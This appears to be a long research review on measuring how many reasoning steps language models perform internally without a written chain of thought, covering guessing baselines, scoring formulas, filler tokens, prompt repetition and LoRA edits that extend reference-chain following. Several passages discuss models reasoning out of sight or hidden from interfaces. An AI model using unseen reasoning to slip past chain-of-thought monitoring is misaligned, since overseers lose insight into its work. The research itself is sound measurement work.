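A score means little unless the tester knows what a model would get without following the chain. In *Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025), models answer by choosing which language to reply in. A typical item tells the model to reply in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. Guessing between the two languages should score 50%, but Llama 4 Scout scored 11.5% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 21.7%. The prompts were in English, models tend to reply in the language of the prompt, and English was always the wrong choice. A score of 60% on this benchmark could therefore reflect a lot of reasoning or just a weak tendency to reply in English.

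Hagendorff and Fabi also ran a smaller version in which English was always correct. Models averaged 86.5%, which the researchers took as evidence against shortcuts, but a model that always replied in English would have scored 100%. The two versions are informative only together, since no fixed choice of language does well in both. In a further test with larger and larger sums, the prompt stated a result that was always about 20% too high or too low. A model could therefore answer correctly by making a rough estimate or by never choosing English. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out such heuristics.

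Guessing on f can do slightly better than 10%, because three hops around a ring of ten digits never lead back to the start. A guesser who excludes the starting digit is right one time in nine. A model that can compute one hop can also exclude the digit it lands on and be right one time in eight, so partial progress raises the score before the model can follow the whole chain.

The scoring rule also affects the baseline. Jin and colleagues used two rules for their chains of assignments. Choice accuracy compares only the values stored at the start of each chain, so random guessing scores 33.3% with three chains. Exact accuracy requires the correct value to rank above every other token in the vocabulary. Unmodified Qwen3-8B's 15.5% on 24-line chains was exact accuracy on programs with two chains, where picking one of the two stored values at random would score 50%. The model's top-ranked token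 was presumably often neither value, which is a different failure from losing track of the chain.

If a task relies on facts the model remembers, the tester can measure guessing by removing information from the question. Yang and colleagues also asked each question without the name (for example, "In the year the person was born") and discarded the question for any model that still answered correctly. They avoided questions with only two possible answers because lucky guesses would be too hard to detect.

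### Length, breadth and prompt size

Longer chains usually make longer prompts. In *NeedleChain* (2025), the chain grows from 5 to 200 linked statements while the prompt grows from about 50 to 2,000 tokens, so either could cause a fall in accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed. *NeedleChain* includes a control with the same names and number of statements but no chain. If accuracy falls just as much on the control, the number of steps is not the cause.

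A tester can also vary the number of steps while holding the prompt constant. *seqBench* (2025) does this with mazes of a fixed size, 40 by 40. *LooGLE v2* (2025) varies the depth of function calls from two to four while keeping the length and format of the input the same, and accuracy still fell with each level. The table f also allows this, since "apply f seven times" can use the same table as "apply f twice".

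Breadth, meaning the number of chains or branches that compete for the model's attention, needs its own control. Jin and colleagues found that unmodified Qwen3-8B's exact accuracy on eight-line chains was 44.5% with two chains and 15.5% with three. Changing how the lines of the two chains were interleaved made almost no difference. Depth can also make a small problem hard. GPT-4o failed on a star graph of 13 nodes with two branches of six, but succeeded on one of 31 nodes with ten branches of three.

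### Measures and their formulas

Accuracy, A, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, N. Skill corrects it for guessing. If b is the accuracy of a guesser, then

skill = (A − b) / (1 − b),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.40 with two options and 0.67 with ten.

Reach is the longest chain that a model follows at a stated accuracy, here 80%. If ℓ is the last length before accuracy first drops below 80%, and the tester measured every length, interpolation gives

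reach = ℓ + (A at ℓ − 0.80) / (A at ℓ − A at ℓ + 1).

If accuracy never drops below 80%, the longest length tested is a lower bound.

A weaker criterion asks only whether the model is detectably above chance. Suppose it gets c of N questions right. The probability that a guesser does at least as well is

p = Σ from i = c to N of (N choose i) bⁱ (1 − b)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

and the model passes if p is no larger than a chosen significance level. Xu and colleagues set this level at 1 in 100,000 and credit a model with a given depth if it passes for at least one of five numbers of branches.

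Composability separates following a chain from knowing its links:

composability = (questions with the chain and every single step right) / (questions with every single step right).

Suppose a model knows both facts for 400 of 1,000 questions and answers 100 of those 400 correctly. Its composability is 25%, though its accuracy on all 1,000 questions may be as low as 10%. Yang and colleagues compute composability after removing questions that a model could guess. To compare models, they use only questions whose single facts all the models know, so that the test is the same for every model.

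When the links are in the prompt, accuracy at one step serves the same purpose. He et al. also described A5 products in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3% at any length from 4 to 16, and the models did equally badly on the two groups that have shortcuts. Since they failed even at the shortest length, the test can't show whether they ran out of serial steps or couldn't do a single multiplication.

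### Three answers for Qwen3-8B

Jin and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 200 programs of each length, with three chains per program. The counts of correct answers below follow from their published choice accuracies, and the last two columns follow from the formulas above with b = 1/3.

| Lines in chain | Correct of 200 | Accuracy | Skill | Probability that a guesser does as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
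| 3 | 167 | 83.5% | 0.75 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 4 | 108 | 54% | 0.31 | about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 83 | 41.5% | 0.12 | about 0.01 |

Accuracy falls from 83.5% at three lines to 54% at four, so the reach, where accuracy crosses 80%, is 3 + (83.5 − 80) / (83.5 − 54), or about 3.1 lines. To score detectably above chance at the 1 in 100,000 level, the model needs at least 97 correct answers out of 200 (48.5%), which it achieves at four lines but not at five. At the 5% level common in many sciences, it would also pass at five lines. The same data therefore support an answer of 3.1, 4 or 5 lines, depending on the criterion.

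Whether a score passes the strict test also depends on the number of questions. If the model had scored 41.5% on 2,048 five-line programs instead of 200, it would have passed easily. Xu and colleagues used 2,048 graphs for the Qwen models but, because of the cost, only 100 for the GPT models. With ten branches, where chance is 10%, a GPT model therefore needed 26% to pass, while a Qwen model needed only about 13%.

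Reach depends less on sample size when accuracy falls steeply. With 200 programs, the 95% interval around 83.5% runs from about 78% to 88%. Qwen3-8B scored 98% at two lines, so its reach would be 2.9 lines even at the bottom of that range.

### Why counts from different studies differ

Studies also disagree about what to count.

| Study | What a length of 3 contains | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, assignments | Two references and the line that holds the value | Longest chain at 80% accuracy |
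| Xu and colleagues, star graphs | Three nodes per branch, with two links between the target and the answer | Greatest depth detectably above chance |
| He and colleagues, group products | Three elements, which take two multiplications | Accuracy at each length |
| *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, function calls | Three calls, each with an addition | Accuracy at each depth |

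These counts are not equivalent even after subtracting one where necessary, because reading a variable's value, searching an unordered list of links and multiplying two elements of A5 may take different numbers of layers. Jin and colleagues measure steps in lines for programs but in hops for questions about fictional facts.

Similar results on two tasks can be misleading. Qwen3-8B has a reach of 3.1 lines on assignments and, without examples in the prompt, a depth of 3 on star graphs. But it got 83.5% of the three-line programs right, while its best skill on three-node branches was only 0.20. It achieved that skill with four branches, where it named the correct node about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

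### Checklist for a published figure

- What counts as one step, and does the count include the line that holds the value?
- Could a solver get the answer by counting, estimating, working backwards or using a cue from the generator?
- Did the tester create new content for each question, or check that the model could not have memorised the answer?
- What would a guesser score, including one with a fixed habit or partial progress?
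- Was accuracy close to 100% at one step?
- Did breadth and prompt size stay the same as the chain grew?
- Does the figure mean 80% accuracy or merely better than chance, and how many questions is it based on?
- Did the model get worked examples or training on the task?

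## Running a model without its chain of thought

To count the steps a model performs internally, testers have to stop it from writing any steps down. The usual methods are to switch reasoning off, prefill the start of the model's answer, limit the length of the reply, and show the model examples that contain only the answer. Testers often combine several of these because a model can still write out some of its working under any one of them.

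### Getting an immediate answer

Many interfaces have a setting that turns reasoning off. If the weights are public, the tester can instead give the model an empty reasoning section, as *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) did with Kimi K2.5. Neither method stops a model from working through the problem in its reply.

A model may also produce reasoning that the interface doesn't show. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that interfaces often report unreliable counts of reasoning tokens. Some counts covered only a transcribed version of the reasoning, and others were larger than the count for the whole output. A reported count of zero is therefore weak evidence that no reasoning took place.

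A very high score can also raise the suspicion that a model reasoned out of sight. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 got 23.2% right and GPT-5.5 got 99.8%. GPT-5.5 may simply be far better at this task, but it would get the same score if it had reasoned out of sight.

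Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply, such as "Answer:", so that the model continues with the answer. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a sequence of numbers and then answer, it wrote out reasoning in 61% of its replies. Prefilling reduced that to 0.3% or less. The interfaces for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did not allow prefilling, so a tester could only ask those models to answer immediately.

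Even an answer without any written reasoning can take several forward passes. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, which usually span more than one token, so the model can read the first digits before it produces the last ones. Problems with single-token answers avoid this.

Limiting output length is the loosest way to prevent a chain of thought. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* allowed 32 tokens, or up to 32 forward passes, for word problems and 64 for MATH. A reply such as "12 × 3 = 36, 36 + 5 = 41" fits within 32 tokens and includes two written steps. A much tighter limit might cut off the answer, although 32 tokens were enough for multiple-choice questions, on which the models scored 68% to 95%.

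Including examples in the prompt makes a model more likely to reply with only the answer, but doesn't guarantee it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put ten examples in each prompt for the experiments in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). Each example was a problem from the same dataset, followed by a reply with only the answer.

### Scoring replies that contain working

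If a model writes out its reasoning in some replies anyway, its score depends on how the tester counts those replies. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning on the 40 hardest of 100 problems and gets 45 of the other 60 right. Discarding the 40 replies gives a score of 75%, and counting them as wrong gives 45%. If the model would have got 10 of the 40 right without written reasoning, its true score is 55%.

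Baherwani and colleagues discarded replies that contained written reasoning, and warn that this can inflate accuracy. Opus 4.5 got 67.4% of the remaining replies right in a set-up where it reasoned 61% of the time, but scored 58.3% and 57.0% in two set-ups that almost eliminated written reasoning. The largest gain they report, from 61.7% to 91.7% for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, has the same problem. The error margins suggest that the higher figure is based on only about 80 of 1,000 replies.

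Greenblatt also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that disables reasoning. He prefilled the reply through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and marked a response wrong if it came back with reasoning. He also used 20 examples instead of 10, which made these models reason much less often.

He worries that prefilling the reply might lower Gemini's score, because a prefilled reply is very unlike what the model normally sees. Gemini might also sometimes reason without OpenRouter passing that reasoning on, which would raise its score. He thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that such hidden reasoning led him to significantly overestimate Gemini 3 Pro. The model scored close to chance on problems that are very hard to solve without working through them step by step, and hidden reasoning should have helped with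 those. He also limited replies to 20 tokens, and a much higher limit made little difference.

### Why the scores are lower bounds

Models trained to reason at length seldom have to answer without reasoning first, so they may do badly at it for reasons unrelated to how many steps they can take. With no examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B got none of Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication problems right. With ten examples it got 90.6% right, using the same layers and weights. Ten examples raised Qwen3-235B's score from 57.3% to 70.3%. A low score may therefore mean only that nobody has found the right prompt yet.

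This reasoning holds only if the model uses neither hidden working nor memorised answers, since either can raise its score above what it could compute in one pass. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5, without written working, correctly answered 80% to 90% of the problems in several well-known competition sets and did no worse on the harder ones. He took this as a sign of memorisation and compiled a new set from less prominent sources.

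### Early tests of filler tokens

Adding filler tokens is one way to try to improve a prompt without letting the model write any working. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, put text such as "a b c d e" before the answer and found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, asked whether transformers could learn to use filler. They trained a small model with four layers and 34 million parameters on a task called 3SUM. The model is given a list of strings of digits and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero when each digit position is added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0.

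A row of dots before the answer lets the model check the pairs in parallel. At one dot, it can add 10 and 73 to get 83 while it adds the other pairs at other dots. In the next layer, it can check at each dot whether a third item brings the sum to zero, as 27 does for 83. At the answer token, it then only has to check whether any dot has a match. A list of 12 items has 66 pairs but needs the same number of layers as a list of four.

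With filler dots, the model reached 100% accuracy. Without them, it did much worse, even after five times as many training steps. On a second task, accuracy was 94% with a copy of the input as filler.

The models learned to use the dots only from training data that mixed rows of dots with written solutions listing the sums of pairs. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results did not teach them this. Pfau and colleagues concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, since ordinary text rarely breaks a problem into parallel parts.

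### Gains on mathematics problems

By December 2025, many models benefited without any such training. Greenblatt tested models on 3,000 generated arithmetic expressions, each with five to seven operations, and 907 mostly easy competition problems. After each problem, he added either the numbers from 1 up to some limit or more copies of the problem. The model then had to answer immediately. The table shows some of his results. Its copy counts include the original problem.

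| Model | Arithmetic | With filler to 100 | With 10 copies | Competition | With filler to 300 | With 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% | 46–47% | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
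| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 28.2% | 30.4% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

The gains for the Opus models and Gemini 2.5 Pro are far too large to be due to chance. For the weaker models, copies improve scores more reliably than filler: GPT-5.2 gained 8.3 points on arithmetic from copies but did not clearly gain from filler. Gemini 3 Pro's fall to 31.8% is probably an artefact, because some amounts of filler made the Gemini models reason much more often, and replies that contained reasoning were counted as wrong.

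Claude 3 Opus was the oldest model with a measurable gain. It solved 19.2% of competition problems when given one copy of each and 21.9% when given five. Greenblatt tested many models, so that result would be weak evidence by itself, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 20.9% to 26.1% is much clearer. He estimates that once a model can use the extra copies, they let it solve problems that take people about 1.3 times as long.

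Small amounts of repetition or filler produce most of the gain. On arithmetic, a second copy of the problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.2% to 55.1%, and 38 more copies added only 4.8 points. Filler that counted to 30 brought its accuracy to 56.5%, and counting to 100 brought it to 58.7%, but counting to 1,000 gave only 55.5%. GPT-4.1 lost almost five points when the filler counted to 1,000.

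Baherwani and colleagues found a similar gain for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic, from 45.8% to 57.0%, and a ten-point gain on multiplication. In other models the effect depended on the task. Filler raised DeepSeek V3.2's multiplication score from 70.6% to 77.9% but did not improve its arithmetic score. Filler also nearly doubles some models' scores on questions that require chaining remembered facts.

### What extra positions can and cannot add

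Filler makes the prompt longer but adds no layers, so it does not lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps in a standard transformer. How much it can help therefore depends on how much of the problem the model can solve in parallel.

One of Greenblatt's examples, in slightly simpler notation, is

(77 − (−56)) − (−65 − (⌊(−35 × 23) / 30⌋ × −68)),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Five of its six operations form a chain: the multiplication by 23, the division, the multiplication by −68 and two subtractions. Only 77 − (−56) can happen separately, so sharing out whole operations among the filler tokens would hardly shorten the work. The tokens could still share out parts of an operation, such as 35 × 20 and 35 × 3.

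Extra positions can also help with a serial chain if the model uses a method that does more total work in fewer sequential steps. In pointer doubling, for example, the model could do each lookup in a round at a different filler token. Extra tokens could also let a model do independent tasks in the same layers, if it had been spreading them over successive layers because a single token's stream couldn't hold them all. Filler can therefore extend what a model can compute without changing the limit set by its layers.

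Repeating the problem also helps because tokens can't attend to later ones. In the first copy, the model processes "77" without access to the rest of the expression. In the second, it can use the whole expression when processing each number, and so work out sooner which operation comes first. Filler tokens after the problem can also attend to all of it, but they don't correspond to its parts.

### Competing explanations for the gain

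A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that filler might help only because the prompt signals that a correct answer matters. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5, which scored 45.2% on the competition problems without filler and about 51% with it. Announcing filler but leaving it out gave 45.8%. Including it without explanation gave 50.4%, and calling it a distraction gave 51.1%. So the tokens themselves improved the score, at least for this model. Their content mattered little, since rows of dots and placeholder Latin did about as well as numbers.

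If the model uses the extra tokens to work on the problem, they should help only when they come after it. Baherwani and colleagues tested this by repeating the word "pause" many times. Adding the repeated word after a multiplication problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%. Accuracy rose only to 73.4% when the word came before the problem, and that placement gave no gain on arithmetic.

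In some models, part of the gain from filler tokens comes from something other than extra computation on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without examples, and filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. They then blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the problem. Accuracy was still 60.7%, so the model could not have been using those tokens to do arithmetic on the problem. They suggest that filler may change how the model distributes its attention or shift the positions of later tokens.

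Filler can also change how a model behaves. With ten examples in the prompt, adding a list of animal names as filler reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model stopped giving short answers.

The model might also make several attempts at the answer in parallel. Baherwani and colleagues suggest this because further training with filler raised the chance that at least one of eight answers was right, but hardly improved the accuracy of single answers. They call the idea speculative. Finding several candidate answers at the filler tokens of one problem would support it.

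The best evidence that some models work on the problem during filler tokens comes from Brauer and colleagues, who examined the internals of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks defines variables with made-up names in terms of one another. In one example, the model must double 50 to get 100, subtract 21 to get 79, double that to get 158, and subtract 29 to get 129. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%, although it had barely helped that model in Greenblatt's tests.

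Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which token the stream is closest to producing. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared in successively higher layers at the position where the model answers. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. On this task, computation with filler looks like an ordinary forward pass spread over more positions, which fits the theory that filler adds room but not depth. The researchers caution that this is a visual comparison on a single task.

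A value that can be read with the logit lens might play no part in the answer. To check, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but different middle values (such as the 79 above). They replaced the data that later tokens receive from the dots in one problem with the corresponding data from the other. The other problem's answer rose from about 236th place to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model's answer changed in 35% of the 409 pairs, but it became the other problem's answer in only 6%. The dots therefore influence the answer, but the model also relies on information from elsewhere.

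These experiments do not contradict the blocked-attention result, because they used different models and tasks. Running the blocking test on DeepSeek V3's equations would show how much of its 30-point gain depends on the dots attending to the problem. Outside researchers cannot run either test on Opus 4.5 or Gemini, because both require access to a model's internal activations.

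## Testing iterated functions and reference chains

A language model that must answer immediately can usually follow a chain in its prompt for two to four steps. Adding layers or loops barely increases that number. But a small amount of training can enable the same model to follow dozens of steps, so the usual limit comes mostly from how models learned to use their layers.

### Chains that models follow without special training

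Jin and colleagues use assignment programs such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B", where each line of the chain is one hop. Each program has two or three chains of equal length, with random names and nouns. The lines come in level order, with all the starting lines first, then all the second lines, and so on.

The table shows how often some of their models preferred the right noun to the other two in programs with three chains. Guessing scores 33%.

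| Model | Layers | 2 lines | 3 lines | 4 lines | 5 lines | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 50% | 41% | 29% | 30% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 81% | 49% | 32% | 28% | 2.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 95% | 69% | 38% | 41% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 98% | 83.5% | 54% | 41.5% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 94% | 94% | 69% | 48% | 3.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 100% | 96% | 69% | 46% | 3.6 |
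| OLMo-3-32B | 64 | 99% | 68% | 43% | 39% | 2.6 |

All thirteen base models in the study scored at least 98% on chains of one line, so they could read the programs. Their median reach was 2.2 lines. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 292 billion parameters, had a reach of 4.0 lines, but it scored only 42% on chains of six lines and 38% on chains of eight.

The function-call test in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* gave similar figures for eleven instruction-tuned models. The prompt lists one-line functions, such as lamp(x) = x + 2, door(x) = lamp(x) + 3 and bell(x) = door(x) + 1, and asks for the value of bell(4), which is 10. Comment lines keep the list at 26 lines whatever the chain's length. Only the first whole number in the reply counts, so a model gains nothing by writing out intermediate values.

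Accuracy was at least 88% with one function and at most 52% with four. The longest chain that a model answered correctly at least 80% of the time was three functions for Qwen2.5-32B, two for Qwen3-14B, Phi-4 and Mistral-Small-24B, and one for the other seven models.

These scores may reflect mental arithmetic more than the ability to follow references. In one variant, the prompt also listed the calls in order, as in "bell(4) → door(4) → lamp(4)", so the model only had to find the constants and add them up. Averaged over chain lengths, this changed accuracy by at most nine points. Errors in single additions don't explain the low scores either. When the researchers sent each function as a separate request and passed its result to the next, eight of the models scored between 43% and 99% on chains of eight, compared with 1% to 15% in a single request.

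Greenblatt gave a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.5, a lookup table for each hop. One table might list the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics for each year, and the next hop would start from the winner's name. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and its accuracy fell at four hops but stayed above 75%. It could do every hop by matching text, but the facts were real, so memory may have helped.

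Xu and colleagues tested models on star graphs, where the model names the first node on the branch that leads to a target. These tests produced the highest counts, partly because their criterion is the most lenient. Without examples, GPT-4o scored detectably above chance on branches of up to four nodes and GPT-5.4 on branches of up to five. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 did so on branches of up to seven.

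With seven nodes, there are six links between the target and the answer. Accuracy can also be above chance but far from reliable. With the examples, GPT-5.4's skill on branches of six nodes corresponds to an accuracy of 83% with two branches but 42% with ten. If the criterion were 80% accuracy, its limit would therefore be at least six nodes with two branches and five with ten.

### Why extra layers and loops add so little

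OLMo-3-32B has the same reach as OLMo-3-7B despite having twice as many layers. Larger models within a family do tend to follow slightly longer chains, but they also differ in width and training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

Looped models allow a cleaner test because researchers can change the number of loops without changing the weights. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers, which it ran four times in training. On programs with three chains, Jin and colleagues measured a reach of 0 lines after one loop, 1.6 after two, 2.3 after three and 2.2 after four or five. Ouro-2.6B has twice as many layers per loop but did only slightly better. Huginn repeats a core of four layers, and its reach was between 1.4 and 1.6 lines with 8, 16 or 32 repeats.

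A confusing answer format does not explain these scores. Adding four solved programs to the prompt raised Ouro-1.4B's exact accuracy on one-line chains from 3% to 100%, but its reach never rose above 3.3 lines. So even if GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, as reported, that alone may not let it follow longer chains, though Ouro and Huginn are far too small for these results to be conclusive.

To find where the chain breaks, the researchers changed one line of a program so that its answer changed. They then ran the model on the altered program, replacing one token's residual stream at one layer with the stream from the original run. If this restored the original answer, that token carried the information that determined the answer at that layer.

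In Qwen3-8B, the final token copies the noun from its line only at about layer 32 of 36. The model selects which noun to copy well before then, mostly in layers 13 to 22. Part of this search happens at the lines of the program, through what Jin and colleagues call a relay: lines pass along the identity of the chain they belong to. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a line's residual stream which chain the line belongs to. It succeeded for the second line almost at once, for the third from layer 9 and for the fourth from layer 17, but never for later lines.

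The final token can add one or two hops. If the question is about the fifth line, the final token only has to step back to the fourth, which already identifies the right chain. A short relay combined with a short search fits the observed reach of about three lines.

It also suggests why depth adds so little. In models with 16 to 64 layers, the information in a reference leaves its own line over a stretch of about seven layers, no wider in deeper models. The remaining layers keep computing but don't extend the chain. Ouro does much the same in a short stretch of its third and fourth loops.

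### A trained edit at one layer

The add-on that raised Qwen3-8B from 15.5% to 99% on 24-line chains is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It changes each token's residual stream *h* where the stream enters layer 14:

h ← s·h + BAh.

The matrix A condenses the stream into eight numbers, and the matrix B turns those eight numbers into an adjustment to the whole stream. The single number s ended up at 1.0006, so it changes almost nothing. A stream in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the LoRA has 2 × 8 × 4,096 + 1 = 65,537 parameters.

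Jin and colleagues trained the first LoRA on 19,200 programs, each with two chains of up to 20 lines. They added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary text, which hardly changed. The edited model was right on 198 of 200 programs with 24-line chains. A second LoRA, trained on chains of up to 40 lines, scored 88% at 48 lines and had a reach of 50.

The rise from 15.5% to 99% overstates how much better the model became at following chains, because the unmodified model scored well below the 50% expected from picking one of the two nouns at random. The same kind of LoRA at layer 26 learned to name a stored noun but not to choose the right one, and scored 54.5%. The LoRA at layer 14 scored 96.5% in the same comparison. So a little over 40 points of the rise come from following the chain, and most of the rest come from learning to answer with one of the two nouns.

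Layer 26 is too late because the model has finished its search by then. Qwen3-8B's reach fell from 20.5 lines with a LoRA at layer 20 to 5.2 lines with one at layer 21.

Once an early LoRA has acted, the relay no longer stops at the fourth line. In programs with 16-line chains, the classifier could identify the chain of every line up to the fifth after layer 16, up to the eighth after layer 19 and up to the sixteenth after layer 22. The lines also attended further up their own chain in later layers, from two lines up at layer 16 to seven at layer 22. These growing jumps let the relay cover 16 lines in a few layers. They are less regular than pointer doubling, because the distance grows by only one or two lines at a time and attention spreads over several earlier lines.

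The model depends on this relay. When the researchers blocked attention in layers 14 to 22 from each line to the line it refers to, accuracy on chains of six, eight and twelve lines fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing between two nouns. Blocking it in layers 23 to 29 left accuracy at 98% or higher.

### Whether the edit adds the ability or releases it

The LoRA acts on each token separately, so the model's original attention heads have to carry information from one line to another. Removing ten heads that read from the preceding line of a chain lowered the edited Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 16-line programs from 89% to 53%, while removing ten random heads from the same layers lowered it to 83%.

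Better evidence comes from earlier versions of OLMo-3-7B, saved during its original training. Jin and colleagues trained the same kind of LoRA on each version. With the LoRA, the model's reach was about 1.5 lines after 21 billion tokens of original training, 10.2 after 84 billion, and 23.7 after 336 billion. The LoRA's training was the same each time, so the difference must come from what the model had learned from text. Without the LoRA, all three versions had a reach below two, so an ordinary test would not have shown this growth.

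The looped models gained even more. The next table gives the reach of Ouro-1.4B on programs with two chains.

| Version of Ouro-1.4B | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| LoRA in the first loop only | not given | 9.5 | 21.5 | 26.3 | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| LoRA in every loop, trained on up to 20 lines | 1.9 | 7.1 | 17.0 | 26.7 | 37.4 | 40.9 |
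| LoRA in every loop, trained on up to 40 lines | not given | 7.4 | 24.6 | 60.0 | 145.5 | at least 160 |

In the second row, the later loops run with their original weights and still continue the chain. Ouro could therefore already use its extra loops once something started the process. More loops help only up to a point. The version in the last row dropped to a reach of 20 lines after twelve loops. Huginn, with its own LoRA, peaked at 58 lines after 16 repetitions and fell to 13 after 64.

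An ordinary transformer can also benefit from repeating layers. The researchers repeated layers 14 to 22 of Qwen3-8B, with a LoRA trained for the purpose. Accuracy on 64-line chains was 34% in a single pass, 66% with one repeat and 92% with two.

### How far the long reach carries over

The longest results come from programs with two chains in level order. When the lines of the two chains were randomly mixed, the first LoRA's accuracy at 24 lines fell from 99% to 76.5%. With three chains, it scored 58% at 16 lines, far above the unmodified model's 8% but well below the 80% that defines reach.

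With two chains, a model can also solve the task by elimination, since a line that doesn't belong to one chain must belong to the other. In some tests on Ouro, hiding the other chain from the program's lines shortened the reach, which suggests that the model partly relied on elimination. With three chains, only hiding a line's own chain had much effect.

Each task needed its own training, although some skill transferred. A LoRA trained on three chains of code also worked on English sentences such as "B means the same as A", raising accuracy on five-line chains from 0% to 94%. A new LoRA raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 41.2% to 97.4% on questions that linked invented facts about fictional people and places. It was trained on questions with two to five hops, but it also raised accuracy on six-hop questions from 23% to 88%.

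Gains were much smaller on MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-hop questions with supporting paragraphs from ordinary text. Jin and colleagues trained LoRAs on MuSiQue itself, and the best one raised Qwen3-8B's score from 52.9% to 64.3%. A LoRA near the end of the network gave no gain, so the middle layers seem to matter here too. But nobody has shown that the model uses the same relay to answer these questions. Nor is an 11-point gain evidence that it can follow 50 references in natural text.

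### Training on one depth at a time

A model may be able to execute a procedure but fail to find it during training. Xu and colleagues tested this by training models on star graphs with only the final answer to learn from. Within each training set, all graphs had the same number of branches and the same depth, which is the number of nodes on a branch. A model that traces the path only partway back from the target can still only guess, so it gets no credit for partial progress.

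They started at depth 3 and moved to the next depth only if a model learned the current one with at least one of five branch counts.

| Model | Training graphs per setting | Greatest depth learned | Settings learned at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | 100,000 | 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 4 of 5 |
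| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 4 of 5 |

The models were almost always right in the settings they learned, so these depths do not depend on the lenient criterion. They first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy then either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at that level while the small transformer began to memorise its training graphs. Giving that transformer 16 or 32 layers did not get it past depth 3.

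No model learned to solve depth-6 graphs by training on them, but Qwen3-32B scored above chance at depths 6, 7 and 8 after training only on depth 5. GPT-4o also went beyond the depth it had trained on. (The paper gives eight as the overall limit, but it also says GPT-4o reached four steps beyond its training depth, which seems to imply nine.) Since the same network could make some progress on these deeper graphs with different weights, too few layers can't be the whole reason it failed to learn from them directly.

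Performance on graphs deeper than those used in training was above chance but fell steadily with depth. Of Qwen2.5-7B's errors on these deeper graphs, 95% named a node on the correct branch but too far from the centre. A model that had learned to go back a fixed number of links would make this mistake. Part of what these models learned may therefore be a procedure for one length that transfers only partly to others.

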